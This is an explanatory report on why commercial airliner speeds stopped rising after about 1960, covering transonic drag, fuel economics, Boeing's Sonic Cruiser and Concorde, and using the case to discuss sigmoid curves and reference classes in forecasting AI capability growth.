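# Why commercial flight stopped getting faster, and what that says about limits on AI capabilities

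## Record speeds, service speeds and kinds of limit

Commercial jet airliners cruise at about the speed they reached when jets entered wide service, around 1960. The Boeing 707, a mainstay of 1960s air travel, had a specified cruising speed of 525 knots, or 604 miles per hour (a knot is one nautical mile per hour). Later jets have specified speeds of about 480 to 510 knots, as the aeronautical engineer Mark Drela pointed out in 2009 in MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* Flying at 480 knots instead of 525 adds only a little over 20 minutes to a trip of 2,100 nautical miles, roughly the distance from New York to Los Angeles. It is more puzzling that airliners got no faster, because their speeds had risen from about 100 knots to more than 500 within a few decades and much faster aircraft were already flying.

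A headline metric is the single number by which the public judges a technology's progress, which for airliners is cruising speed. A stall here means a long period in which a headline metric stops rising after sustained growth, not the aerodynamic stall in which a wing loses lift. The question for AI forecasting is whether such a stall is evidence of where AI capabilities will stop. Since 2024, several writers have argued that AI will level off as aircraft speed did, and others have disputed the comparison.

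### Three measures of speed

The record level is the best performance anyone has achieved, and the service level is what ordinary users get. Air travel has two service levels worth watching, the airliner's cruising speed and the passenger's door-to-door travel time, and neither has followed the records.

The official record for the fastest jet flight is 3,529.56 km/h (2,193 mph), set by a Lockheed SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft on 28 July 1976 and listed in *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, an entry from the Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), which ratifies aviation records. *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, by AI Impacts, a group that collects historical data for AI forecasting, found that the record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until the British Fairey Delta 2 flew in 1956, and by 129 mph a year from then until 1965. The SR-71 added only 123 mph to the 1965 record, and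 no jet has officially flown faster since.

People had already flown faster than that record by 1976. On 3 October 1967 William Knight flew the rocket-powered X-15A-2 to Mach 6.7 (the Mach number is speed divided by the local speed of sound), or 4,520 mph. According to the Air Force Flight Test Center's *October 3, 1967*, no crewed airplane has ever gone faster. Heat damaged a dummy engine under the fuselage so severely that it fell off in flight. The X-15 is not on the usual list of records, which covers aircraft that take off under their own power, because a bomber carried it aloft. Code One's *Absolute Blackbirds* recounts that several pilots also exceeded the SR-71's record speed outside sanctioned attempts, so records partly reflect who chose to make an official attempt.

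Cruising speed stopped rising earlier. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere* (1999) reports that propeller airliners went from about 100 to 300 knots in 20 years, jets began at about 450 knots at the end of the 1950s, and most of the fleet of the late 1990s averaged about 500. These figures suggest a modest gain, while Drela's show a modest loss, because 450 knots is a general level for early jets and 525 is the specification of one model. Other accounts of the 707 support the higher figure. Fortune's *The Selling of the 707* (1957) reported a planned cruise close to 600 mph, about 520 knots, and The Geography of Transport Systems' *Boeing 707* gives the jump from propeller to jet as 350 to 590 mph. By either comparison, cruising speed has changed by only about a tenth since the first jets.

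Flights take longer than they did in the 1960s. New York to Los Angeles took five hours then and takes more than six now, while New York to Washington has gone from 45 minutes to 75, according to BBC Worklife's *Why Airlines Make Flights Longer on Purpose*. Slower aircraft explain little of this. *Where did the time go?* (Zhang, Salant and Van Mieghem, 2018) examined 43 million US domestic flights between 1997 and 2017, all on routes that the same airline served throughout. Scheduled duration rose by 8.1%, but average time in the air rose only from 120.6 to 121.9 minutes. The paper attributes roughly 45% of the increase to extra time on the ground and about as much to airlines padding their schedules so that more flights count as punctual.

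Some routes can look worse than the average. *Airlines are padding flight times*, a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer, put the trip from Kennedy Airport to Los Angeles at 18 minutes longer than in 1995, with more time at the gate, on the taxiway and in the air, but the share of late arrivals had fallen from 51% to 37%. The size of the padding is less certain. *Harvard researcher unearths data airlines don’t want you to notice* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that the economist Maxwell Tabarrok estimated it at 20 minutes a flight. That is more than the whole increase Zhang and colleagues measured, though Tabarrok's data start a decade earlier. Tabarrok also found that delays of three hours or more are four times as common as they were 30 years ago.

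The flight is in any case only one part of the trip. Monmousseau, Marzuoli and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and comparing door-to-door travel times for air transportation*, write the total as a sum of five terms:

T = t(to) + t(dep) + t(in) + t(arr) + t(from)

A door-to-door journey by air consists of the ride to the airport, the wait there before departure, the flight, the time in the arrival airport and the ride to the final address. For Amsterdam to Paris, one study assumes 90 minutes at the departure airport, as airlines advise, 80 minutes in flight and 45 minutes at the arrival airport. An aircraft a tenth faster would save about 7 of those 215 minutes. In the study's model, cutting the two airport waits by a total of 45 minutes raised the share of Paris districts that a traveller could reach within four and a half hours, by plane or train, from 78% to nearly all. On a twelve-hour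 flight, however, flying a tenth faster would save over an hour.

### Four kinds of limit

A metric can stop rising for reasons that have very different implications for its future. Four kinds of limit recur in the cases ahead.

- A physical limit comes from the laws of nature, and no budget can lift it. The Carnot efficiency, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work, is an example.
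- An economic limit is the point at which the next gain costs more than anyone will pay for it. Airlines could fly somewhat faster, but they would burn more fuel per passenger-mile.
- A regulatory limit comes from law or from the need for official permission. Many countries forbid supersonic flight over their land.
- A demand limit is the point at which users gain little from further improvement, even at a modest price. The short-haul commuter aircraft of around 1980 are an example.

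The commuter case comes from *Quest for Performance* (Loftin, 1985), a technical history of aircraft design published by NASA. Some commuter aircraft had fixed landing gear and strut-braced wings, which designers of faster aircraft had dropped decades before. Loftin judged these features sensible because speed was unimportant on such short trips and low purchase and maintenance costs were critical.

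AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) gives a similar list of causes and adds that research effort can move elsewhere. Several technologies stopped improving during the Second World War, when research priorities changed. Prices can have the same effect, since manufacturers have less reason to build a more efficient tractor when fuel gets cheaper. In this report, substitution means that effort moves from a stalled metric to another way of serving the same users.

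The four kinds of limit rarely act alone. Physics determines what a gain in speed requires, and buyers and governments decide whether the gain justifies it. By Loftin's rule of thumb for propeller aircraft, top speed varies roughly as the cube root of P/f, where P is engine power and f is the drag area, meaning the area of a flat plate that would meet the same air resistance as the whole aircraft. Unless designers also reduce drag, flying ten percent faster therefore takes about a third more power, and flying twice as fast takes eight times the power.

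Air forces supplied that extra power. The SPAD XIII, one of the best fighters at the end of the First World War, had 24 horsepower for each square foot of drag area, and the P-51 of the Second World War had 392. That 16-fold increase would by itself raise top speed about 2.5 times, the cube root of 16. The top speeds of high-performance aircraft rose more than threefold in the same period, from about 125 mph to nearly 450. Superchargers and adjustable propellers, which let aircraft use their full power in thin air at high altitude, account for much of the difference.

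An airline weighs the same trade-off for paying passengers and reaches a different answer, and a private owner may reach a third. Drela expected the higher fuel consumption of supersonic flight to matter less to operators of business jets than to airlines. The economic limit on speed therefore differs for each kind of buyer, though the physics is the same. The sonic boom also involves both a physical limit and a human decision. An ordinary supersonic design unavoidably produces a shock wave, but governments kept such aircraft off overland routes because they chose not to tolerate the noise. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change combined physical and economic limits when it forecast no significant rise in average airliner speed for 50 years, "as a result of physical and cost limitations".

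The distinction matters because the limits end in different ways. A stall caused by fuel prices, laws or tastes may end when they change. Even a physical limit often applies only to a particular design, and another design can reach the same goal. Operational propeller aircraft have gained no top speed since the Second World War. Loftin explains that this is because conventional propellers lose efficiency as the air around the blades begins to compress near the speed of sound, a problem that jet engines avoided.

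### Sigmoids and chains of sigmoids

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises almost exponentially at first, then bends and flattens. The standard formula is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When x is far below zero, this nearly equals the exponential e^x. The curve is steepest at x = 0, its inflection point, and then approaches a ceiling of 1. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which often covers AI forecasting, gives the example of the total number of cases in an epidemic. The count multiplies as each patient infects others, then levels off once so many people have had the disease that few remain to catch it.

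Propeller speed records rose quickly until the 1930s and then nearly leveled off. Loftin lists records of 127 mph in 1913, 267 in 1923, 441 in 1934 and 469 on the eve of the Second World War. Three decades later, in 1969, a heavily modified Grumman fighter reached 483 mph, a gain of 14 mph.

The overall speed record kept rising after propeller aircraft levelled off, because the turbojet had arrived with a much higher speed limit. Loftin describes the evolution of the airplane as a series of plateaus, on each of which engineers refined one basic configuration until something like the jet engine or the swept wing made the next possible. Ray Kurzweil generalises this pattern in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, where he argues that a method yields exponential growth until engineers exhaust it, and a new method then continues the growth. Over a long enough period, a series of these S-shaped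 curves can look like a single exponential. Between 1913 and 1976 the airspeed record doubled about every 15 years on average. If that rate had continued to the present, the record would now be roughly 21,000 mph, faster than a satellite in low orbit.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, prove a version of this for technologies that multiply one another's effect. They take the product of k sigmoids whose inflection points are evenly spaced in time. Before the first inflection point all k factors are growing, and the product rises as e^(kx). As each factor flattens it stops contributing, so the growth rate steps down from k towards zero, and after the last inflection point the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. Over any short stretch the curve can still look exponential. For the growth rate to hold steady,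 new sigmoids would have to keep arriving as fast as the old ones flatten, and nothing in the mathematics guarantees that they will. (Aircraft fit the theorem only loosely, since the jet engine mostly replaced the propeller and did not multiply its effect.)

A smooth past curve is therefore weak evidence about the next bend. Ge and colleagues concede that data alone cannot decide between an exponential and a sigmoid. They fitted a single sigmoid to the time horizons of AI models and placed the inflection point in June 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the next model to appear after their analysis broke away from the predicted plateau. Forecasters of solar power made the same mistake for years, expecting installations to level off after each rise.

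Astral Codex Ten is less convincing on aircraft. The essay claims that ramjets, the last technology in the chain, reached a fundamental limit at about 3,500 km/h. But the FAI lists the SR-71, which set the record, as a turbojet. Its pilots sometimes flew faster than the record, and the X-15 had already flown twice as fast with a rocket. The essay's other explanation, that nobody had the economic or regulatory will to build the next technology, fits the evidence better.

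### Reference classes and base rates

If forecasters can't tell from the curve where it will bend, they can look at how similar cases turned out. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to guide a forecast, and the base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. For example, if 600 of every 1,000 people comparable to a customer lived to 80, an insurer estimating the customer's chance of reaching that age would start from a base rate of 60% and adjust from there.

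The trouble lies in "comparable". The author of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* asks about his own chance of living to 80 and observes that he is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname. Each description puts him in a different class, the share of people who reach 80 probably differs from one to the next, and the frequencies themselves do not reveal which class is the right one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Common sense throws out the vowels, but only because people already have some idea of what makes a life longer or shorter. Choosing a class therefore takes a view about causes, which is awkward for a method whose attraction is that it seems to do without one. (Where the causes are unknown, some forecasters fall back on the Lindy rule, the assumption that a trend will probably last about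 as long again as it has lasted already.)

Small classes also give coarse frequencies. In a class of five stalled technologies, the frequency can be 20% or 40% but nothing in between, so counting one doubtful case differently changes it by 20 percentage points.

Aircraft speed is a doubtful case of this sort. Someone compiling a list of stalled technologies could date the stall to about 1960 using airliner cruising speed, 1967 using the fastest crewed airplane, or 1976 using the official jet record. They could also group aircraft with other means of transport, other products that customers buy mainly on price, or other technologies whose side effects governments restrict. Which group fits depends on what held the airliner back.

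## Subsonic airliners: why cruising speed settled near Mach 0.8

The cost of fuel was the main reason airliners did not get faster. In 2001 every airliner in service except Concorde cruised at about 80 to 85% of the speed of sound, according to CNN Money's *Boeing drops super-jumbo* (2001). A little above that range, drag rises so steeply that each further gain in speed requires a great deal of fuel. Designers know how to delay that rise to higher speeds, but twice, in the 1970s and again in 2002, the industry chose to use new technology to save fuel rather than to fly faster.

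### Drag near the speed of sound

Air speeds up as it passes over the curved top of a wing, so it can reach the speed of sound while the aircraft is still flying well below it. Mason's *Transonic Aerodynamics of Airfoils and Wings* (2006) describes how this flow changes as the aircraft accelerates. At the critical Mach number, the flow reaches the speed of sound at a single point on the upper surface. At higher speeds, a pocket of supersonic flow spreads from that point and usually ends in a shock wave, a thin front where the air slows abruptly and its pressure jumps. The shock produces wave drag directly, and it also adds friction by thickening the boundary layer, the slow-moving air next to the wing's skin. As speed increases further, the shock strengthens and moves towards the back of the wing.

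Engineers call the speed at which this becomes expensive the drag divergence Mach number. Mason defines it as the Mach number M at which the slope dC(D)/dM reaches 0.10, where C(D) is the drag coefficient, a measure of drag that allows for speed, air density and wing area. An empirical formula gives the size of the wave drag:

wave drag coefficient = 20 (M − M(crit))⁴

Here M(crit) is the critical Mach number, which in this model is about 0.11 below drag divergence. The fourth power makes wave drag rise very steeply. For a wing whose drag diverges at Mach 0.81, the wave drag coefficient is about 0.002 at Mach 0.80 and 0.020 at Mach 0.88. An airliner with a lift coefficient of 0.5 and a lift-to-drag ratio of 17 has a total drag coefficient of about 0.03, so flying 10% faster with the same wing would raise its drag by roughly 60%.

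Designers can delay the rise by sweeping the wing back, because shocks depend mainly on the part of the airflow that crosses the wing at right angles to its leading edge. Mason gives a rule for estimating how much this helps:

M(dd) = κ/cos Λ − t/cos² Λ − C(L)/(10 cos³ Λ)

M(dd) is the drag divergence Mach number, Λ the sweep angle, t the wing's thickness divided by its front-to-back width, and C(L) the lift coefficient. κ represents the quality of the airfoil, the wing's cross-section, and is 0.87 for an older type and 0.95 for the supercritical airfoil, a flatter-topped shape that NASA engineer Richard Whitcomb developed in the 1960s to weaken the shock. A straight wing with the older type of airfoil, a thickness of 11% and a lift coefficient of 0.5 reaches drag divergence at Mach 0.71. Sweeping it back by 35 degrees raises that to 0.81.

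Sweep has drawbacks, however. For a given span, a swept wing is longer and therefore heavier. Its flaps work less well at takeoff and landing, it is more prone to flutter, and lift shifts towards the tips, which can then stall first and pitch the nose up. Mason advises using as little sweep as possible.

The supercritical airfoil let designers either fly faster or sweep the wing less. By the same rule, a supercritical wing with 35 degrees of sweep reaches drag divergence at about Mach 0.90, and one with 15 degrees matches the older wing's 0.81. Airlines in the 1960s had wanted to cruise at Mach 0.9 or 0.95, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Supercritical Airfoil*. NASA flew the new wing on a converted Navy fighter in 1971 and presented the results to industry the next year. Manufacturers then kept cruising speed near Mach 0.8 and used the wing to save fuel, because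 airlines now said they preferred range and economy to speed. Boeing reduced wing sweep from 35 degrees on the 707 to 31.6 degrees on the 777, according to figures Drela gave MIT School of Engineering.

### The Breguet range equation

The usual tool for weighing speed against fuel is the Breguet range equation, which gives the distance an aircraft can fly in level cruise:

R = (V/c) × (L/D) × ln(W1/W2)

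- R is the range.
- V is the airspeed.
- c is the specific fuel consumption, the weight of fuel an engine burns per hour for each unit of thrust.
- L/D is the ratio of lift to drag.
- W1 and W2 are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise, so their difference is the fuel burned.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

Radovitzky derives the equation for engineering students in *Breguet Range Equation*. In level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, so the engines must supply a thrust of W divided by L/D. Multiplying that thrust by c gives the fuel burned per hour, and dividing by V gives the fuel burned per mile. Each mile therefore burns fuel equal to a fixed fraction of the aircraft's current weight, and adding up those fractions as the weight falls from W1 to W2 produces the logarithm.

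A typical airliner burns 0.5 pounds of fuel per hour for each pound of thrust and has a lift-to-drag ratio (L/D) of 17. At 480 knots, it needs fuel equal to 20% of its landing weight to fly 3,000 nautical miles. To fly 6,000 nautical miles it needs 44%, more than twice as much, because it must also carry the fuel for the later part of the trip.

For given weights, range depends on V × (L/D)/c, so designers try to make that product large. Flying faster would save fuel if L/D and c stayed the same, but both change with speed. Drela notes in *Design Drivers of Energy-Efficient Transport Aircraft* that c rises roughly as the 0.7 power of the Mach number when the engine is optimised for each speed. Flying 10% faster then raises V/c by only 3%, and a loss of more than 3% in L/D cancels the benefit. For the wing in the earlier example, L/D would fall from 17 to between 10 and 11, and range would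 drop by more than a third.

A new wing could avoid much of that loss, so it is fairer to compare aircraft optimised for different speeds. Drela did this in a computer model of a Boeing 737-sized airliner, designing a separate aircraft for each cruising speed between Mach 0.70 and 0.80. When he slowed the existing design without changing anything else, it burned more fuel. When he also optimised the sweep, wing shape, engine and altitude, slower aircraft burned less, and the saving grew with each feature he allowed to vary. Each airliner is designed around a particular speed and would need a different design to suit another, so caution alone does not explain why airliners fly no faster.

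### High-bypass engines

The engine is one of the features that change most. A jet engine produces thrust by throwing air backwards, and it wastes the energy left in the moving air. Thrust is proportional to the mass of air times the speed the engine adds to it, but the wasted energy grows with the square of that added speed. An engine that moves twice as much air and adds half as much speed produces the same thrust and wastes half as much energy.

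High-bypass engines use this principle. A large front fan sends most of the air around the turbine instead of through it. Drela told MIT School of Engineering in 2009 that the newest designs sent up to 93% of the air around the turbine. Their intakes were nearly 10 feet across, more than twice as wide as those on older engines.

These engines are most efficient at lower speeds than the ones they replaced. In the limit of a very high bypass ratio, c rises almost in proportion to the Mach number, so flying faster barely increases V/c. The casing around the fan also adds more drag at higher speeds. Air must enter the fan at about Mach 0.6 whatever the aircraft's speed, so a faster aircraft has to slow the incoming air more, and more of it spills around the outside of the casing. In Drela's example, air passes over the casing at Mach 1.00 when the aircraft flies at Mach 0.80, but at only Mach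 0.84 when it flies at Mach 0.72. A slower aircraft can therefore carry a larger fan with less added drag, and the larger fan saves more fuel.

### The cost index

Once an airline owns an aircraft, it can still choose how fast to fly it. The aim is to minimise the cost of each mile:

cost per mile = (fuel price × fuel flow + hourly cost) / ground speed

The hourly cost covers crew, maintenance and any leasing charges that depend on flying time. Pilots enter a single number, the cost index, and the flight computer finds the cheapest speed. Airbus's *Getting to Grips with the Cost Index* (1998) defines it as the cost of a minute of flight divided by the price of a kilogram of fuel. The computer minimizes fuel use when the index is zero and flight time when the index is at its maximum.

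The table below uses Airbus' data for an A330 that weighs 200 tonnes at takeoff and flies 3,000 nautical miles, about the distance from New York to London. Airbus put the time-related costs of this type at $17 to $37 a minute and used a fuel price of $0.25 a kilogram in its examples. The table assumes $25 a minute and compares each setting with a cost index of zero. The last column triples the fuel price.

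| Cost index | Minutes saved | Extra fuel (kg) | Change in cost, fuel at $0.25/kg | Change in cost, fuel at $0.75/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 50 | 9 | 220 | −$170 | −$60 |
| 80 | 13 | 550 | −$188 | +$88 |
| 100 | 15 | 720 | −$195 | +$165 |
| 150 | 18 | 1,100 | −$175 | +$375 |
| 200 | 20 | 1,750 | −$63 | +$813 |

At the lower fuel price, the cheapest setting is 100, which matches the definition (25 divided by 0.25). At the higher price, the cheapest setting in the table is 50, and the flight takes six minutes longer.

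The prices are from 1998, but the narrow range of flight times matters more. Only 20 minutes separate the slowest and fastest settings on a flight of about six and a half hours. Suppose that 250 passengers would each pay 20 cents for every minute saved, or $12 an hour. The value of a minute would triple to $75, but the best setting at the lower fuel price would rise only to 150, shortening the flight by three minutes. The range is similarly narrow for other aircraft. *Fuel Conservation Strategies* (Roberson, 2007), an article for Boeing's customers, gives the cruising speed of a Boeing 757 as Mach 0.778 at an index of zero, 0.794 at 70 and 0.847 at the maximum. Even with free fuel, an airline could fly this aircraft only 9% faster than at the speed that uses the least fuel.

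Roberson reports that one airline was flying slightly too fast for its own costs. A study of its 737 and MD-80 fleets found that lower cost indices would add one to three minutes to a 1,000-mile trip and save $4 million to $5 million a year.

Fuel prices alone can't explain why cruising speeds didn't change. Airbus notes that fuel made up 45% of some airlines' costs after the price rises of the 1970s, and that the share had fallen to about 20% by 1998. Cheaper fuel made it worth flying existing aircraft slightly faster to save a few minutes, but a substantial gain in speed needed a new design, which Boeing offered in 2001.

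### The Sonic Cruiser

On 29 March 2001 Boeing unveiled the Sonic Cruiser, a long-range airliner with a large wing at the back and a small one near the nose. In a progress report, Boeing (2002) gave its speed as up to Mach 0.98, 15 to 20% faster than conventional airliners, with about the same fuel use per passenger as the widebody twinjets of the day. Aviation Week reported in April 2001 that Boeing expected it to take an hour off the six-and-a-half-hour flight from New York to London, which agrees with the claimed speed. Some other reported savings are too large for that speed, since an aircraft 20% faster cuts flying time by only a sixth. FlightGlobal later put the saving on transatlantic flights at two hours, and *The Sonic Cruiser*, a Stanford University business-school case, recounts a promise to cut the San Francisco to Tokyo trip by a third.

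Airlines were enthusiastic at first. When Boeing asked airline executives to choose between the Sonic Cruiser and the 747X, an enlarged jumbo jet, they preferred the Sonic Cruiser. Richard Branson of Virgin Atlantic expected to order three to six. Gordon Bethune, the head of Continental Airlines, said he would buy it if the economics worked. Walt Gillette, who ran the programme, argued that faster aircraft would earn more because each could make more trips. He said an airline could carry 25% more people a year between London and Singapore.

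To judge the Sonic Cruiser, Boeing's engineers compared it with a conventional airliner that used the same new materials and electrical systems, later called the Super Efficient Airplane. Boeing projected that the conventional design would burn about 10% less fuel than the Sonic Cruiser and 17 to 20% less per passenger than the 767-300, according to Guy Norris of Flight International. In October 2002 Boeing met a group of airlines to discuss the two designs, and none of the airlines rated cruising at Mach 0.96 to 0.98 highly. Many airline executives doubted that passengers would pay for the extra speed, the Taipei Times (2002) reported. Boeing dropped the Sonic Cruiser that December, and the Super Efficient Airplane became the 787, which cruises at Mach 0.85.

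This is about as close to an experiment on the value of speed as the industry has come. The same manufacturer offered the same customers two aircraft, with much the same technology and the same planned entry into service in 2008. One offered more speed and the other lower fuel consumption. (A later account in Tech Briefs' *Supercritical Wing Design Cuts Billions in Fuel Costs* treats them as one aircraft, a 787 that Boeing slowed from Mach 0.9 to 0.85 for a 20% fuel saving. Press reports from 2002 describe two separate designs.)

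Nobody built a Sonic Cruiser, so estimates of how much extra fuel it would have burned to fly faster are uncertain projections. Norris's figures imply that it would have burned about 11% more than its rival. If it had only matched the 767's fuel use, as Boeing's own statement might suggest, it would have burned 20 to 25% more than that rival. Airbus, which was selling a competing aircraft, the A380, claimed that the Sonic Cruiser would burn 40% more than existing jets.

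The timing is a bigger difficulty, because the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 came between the airlines' first reaction and their final one. Airlines lost $13 billion that year and another $11.3 billion in 2002, and business travellers stopped buying expensive tickets. Alan Mulally, who headed Boeing's airliner division, blamed the combination of recession and terrorism for the change of plan. Airlines might have bought the faster aircraft in a better year.

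Two things count against that. The early enthusiasm came from a comparison with a larger jumbo jet, so it shows little about how airlines would have chosen between speed and economy. Manufacturers had also made the same choice with the supercritical wing three decades earlier, when they too had the option of cruising at about Mach 0.9. The 1973 oil shock may have reinforced that decision, so neither episode isolates the choice between speed and economy. But the result was the same both times, under different economic conditions.

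### Time from door to door

The length of the whole trip helps explain why passengers are reluctant to pay for speed. Flying 10% faster cuts flight time by about 9% (1 − 1/1.1), so if the flight takes up a share f of the total journey time, the journey shortens by about 9% × f.

For the Amsterdam to Paris trip described earlier, that came to about 3%. The flight takes up a larger share of the trip from New York to London, which lasts ten and a quarter hours with the same airport waits and a 45-minute ride at each end. Flying 10% faster saves about 35 minutes, or just under 6%, and somewhat less in practice because the aircraft spends part of the flight climbing and descending. The full hour that the Sonic Cruiser would have saved is about 10% of the trip.

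Boeing designed the Sonic Cruiser for long routes, where speed saves the most time. Almost all passengers would value saving an hour or two, but the airlines doubted they could charge enough for it to cover the fuel. Some also saw practical problems. Emirates, for example, was concerned about the effect on schedules and airport operations. A faster aircraft makes more trips only if the saved time adds up to another usable departure, and arriving an hour earlier can be useless if the airport is closed or the connecting flight still leaves at the same time.

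### What improved in place of speed

While cruising speed stayed the same, manufacturers kept improving the other terms in the Breguet equation, which made flights cheaper and longer rather than faster.

Engines improved the most, according to Drela, largely because jet engines were still a young technology in the 1950s. Better designs compress the air more before burning fuel in it, which extracts more work from the same heat. The engines on 737s of the 1980s raised the air to about 30 times its intake pressure, and the later GE90 on the 777 raised it to about 40 times. Fans also grew, sending more of the air around the engine's core. The Super Efficient Airplane's engines were to send ten parts of air around the core for each part through it, compared with six on the Sonic Cruiser.

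Improvements to wings and structures also saved fuel. According to Tech Briefs, winglets, the small upright surfaces at the wingtips, cut fuel use by 4 to 6%. Stronger materials help large aircraft most, because structural weight grows faster than size. In Drela's model, a material that can bear 50% more stress for its weight cuts fuel use by 13% on a 737-sized aircraft and by 20% on a 777-sized one. Designers can use some of the extra strength to make the wing longer and thinner, so that it produces less drag for the same lift.

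An aircraft that burns 20% less fuel per mile can also fly about 25% farther on the same amount, so airlines can use it on routes that once needed a stop. Skipping the stop can save a passenger more time than a faster cruise would.

How much an airline saves by burning less fuel depends on the price of fuel. Burning 20% less lowers total costs by 9% when fuel makes up 45% of them, and by 4% when it makes up 20%. Norris reported that Boeing promised operating costs per seat for the Super Efficient Airplane 15 to 20% below those of the 767. Accident rates and inflation-adjusted fares have also fallen a long way since the 1960s.

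Fuel costs have also kept airlines from making seats roomier. Drela estimated that making a 737's seats 20% wider and spacing them 20% farther apart would raise its fuel use by about 15%. Passengers often complain about cramped seats, but an airline that gave them more room would have to recover the cost in higher fares.

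## Supersonic airliners: Concorde and its rivals

The airlines that rejected the Sonic Cruiser in 2002 turned down a speed gain of 15 to 20%. Four decades earlier, governments had set out to more than double the speed of airliners and had paid most of the cost. Britain and France built Concorde, and the Soviet Union built the Tupolev Tu-144. The United States spent over $800 million on the Boeing 2707 without completing an aircraft. Forecasters expected airlines to buy hundreds of supersonic airliners, but only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and none has flown passengers since 2003. The underlying problem was cost, because Concorde burned three to four times as much fuel per seat as a Boeing 747. Noise restrictions and the oil shock of 1973 made matters worse.

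### A treaty with no exit clause

In March 1959 a committee of British manufacturers and government researchers recommended an airliner that could carry about 150 people across the Atlantic at 1,200 mph or more. It estimated airlines might buy 150 to 500 supersonic aircraft. The committee knew these would burn more fuel, but each could make more trips, so an airline would need fewer of them. Supersonic flights would then cost about as much as subsonic ones, as long as fuel remained a small part of an airline's costs.

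Government papers cited in Owen's *Concorde* (2002) show that ministers had doubts from the start. In November 1962 the Cabinet heard that airlines would want more than 400 supersonic airliners by 1975, but that the planned Anglo-French aircraft might win "substantially less than 170" of those sales. Henry Brooke, who had doubted the project's commercial viability as a Treasury minister that summer, worried that neither the manufacturers nor the state airline BOAC would risk their own money. The committee reviewing the plan agreed that it made no sense on normal economic grounds, but some members feared that Britain would lose its place in the large-airliner business if America and Russia went ahead alone. FlightGlobal's *Supersonic Decision*, published that December, gave a similar summary of the argument, that supersonic airliners were coming whether or not they made commercial sense.

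The two governments signed a treaty on 29 November 1962. The UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963) has seven articles, which divide the work, the spending and the sales income equally. None of them deals with withdrawal, and the text contains no penalty for cancelling, although some later accounts mention one. A minister confirmed to Parliament that there was no break clause (Hansard, 1973).

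The lack of an exit made cancellation riskier. When a new Labour government tried to leave in 1964, it found that it was bound by an international treaty rather than a commercial contract. France could sue, and according to *A Treaty too Far?*, a history of the episode, the government concluded that cancelling would probably cost more than continuing. Britain could leave safely only if France agreed that circumstances had fundamentally changed. In early 1974, with the market virtually gone, officials from both countries concluded that they had, but their governments still decided to finish the 16 production aircraft. Concorde's completion is therefore poor evidence that its sponsors expected it to make money.

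The order book was poor evidence too. By 1967, 16 airlines had taken 74 options on Concorde, but these only reserved places in the delivery queue. George Edwards, who ran the British manufacturer, called them "phoney orders". Airlines took them largely because they feared being left behind by competitors, and many reserved the planned American aircraft as well. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was even more optimistic than the British. According to AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?*, it predicted that manufacturers could sell as many as 500 supersonic airliners by 1990.

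### Wings and engines for two speeds

Julian Amery, the British aviation minister, told Parliament that Concorde would cruise at Mach 2.2 and cut the Atlantic crossing from seven and a half hours to about three (Hansard, 1962). It would also have to take off and land on ordinary runways, but a shape suited to supersonic cruise is poorly suited to takeoff and landing, and vice versa.

A thin wing with a short span has the least drag at supersonic speed, but it produces little lift at low speed. One early study proposed a 300,000-pound aircraft that could carry only 15 passengers across the Atlantic, according to AIN (2003). British researchers got around this problem with the slender delta, a long, narrow triangular wing. When a delta flies with its nose high, the air separates from the wing's leading edges and rolls up into two stable vortices, and the low pressure inside them adds lift.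 But flying this way also creates a lot of drag, so the aircraft needs very powerful engines to take off.

The engines had a similar problem. At Mach 2 the exhaust has to leave the engine faster than the aircraft is flying, and the wide fan of a high-bypass engine would cause too much drag. So Concorde used turbojets, which are narrow and have a fast exhaust. They work well at Mach 2 but are loud and waste fuel on the runway.

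Supersonic air also has to slow down before it enters the engine. Concorde's intakes used moving ramps to slow it by about 1,000 mph within 14 feet. Owen reports that the engine supplied just over 80% of the thrust at takeoff, but at Mach 2 the intake and exhaust systems supplied 92%. Getting these parts to work together was probably the hardest job in the project. Test crews flew over 400 hours on the intake controls alone. They flew about 5,500 hours in total, compared with fewer than 1,500 for the 747.

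Heat limited Concorde's top speed. At Mach 2, friction with the air warmed its skin to about 100°C and lengthened the aircraft by about eight inches. An aluminium alloy could withstand this, but flying close to Mach 3 would have required stainless steel and titanium.

*Concorde: Not Just a Commercial Failure - Also One of Engineering* blames much of the aircraft's failure on a lack of engine power. Concorde's planned weight rose from 262,000 pounds to 412,000. For a fixed takeoff distance, the thrust required grows with the square of the weight, so the heavier design needed about 2.5 times the thrust. The engines could not supply it without afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust and more than doubled fuel consumption, from 92,500 to 198,400 pounds an hour. The afterburners weighed 7,600 pounds and, by the essay's estimate, used at least 15,000 pounds of extra fuel per flight.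 Together, the afterburners and extra fuel weighed nearly as much as Concorde's maximum payload.

### Payload and fuel

Concorde weighed about 400,000 pounds at takeoff. Half of that was fuel, and only 25,000 pounds, or about 6%, was payload (passengers, baggage and freight). The usual figure for a 747 is 20%. A 747 had more room for payload because it needed only about a quarter of its takeoff weight for fuel when carrying its maximum payload. Concorde's structure, engines and equipment don't explain the difference, since they made up about 44% of its weight, compared with about 50% implied by the figures for an early 747 in Aircraft Investigation, a reference site.

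Such a small payload left little room for error. If Concorde's structure grew by 1% of takeoff weight, or 4,000 pounds, the payload had to shrink by 16%. On a 747, the same proportional growth would cut the payload by about 5%. With 2% less range, Concorde could not have crossed the Atlantic.

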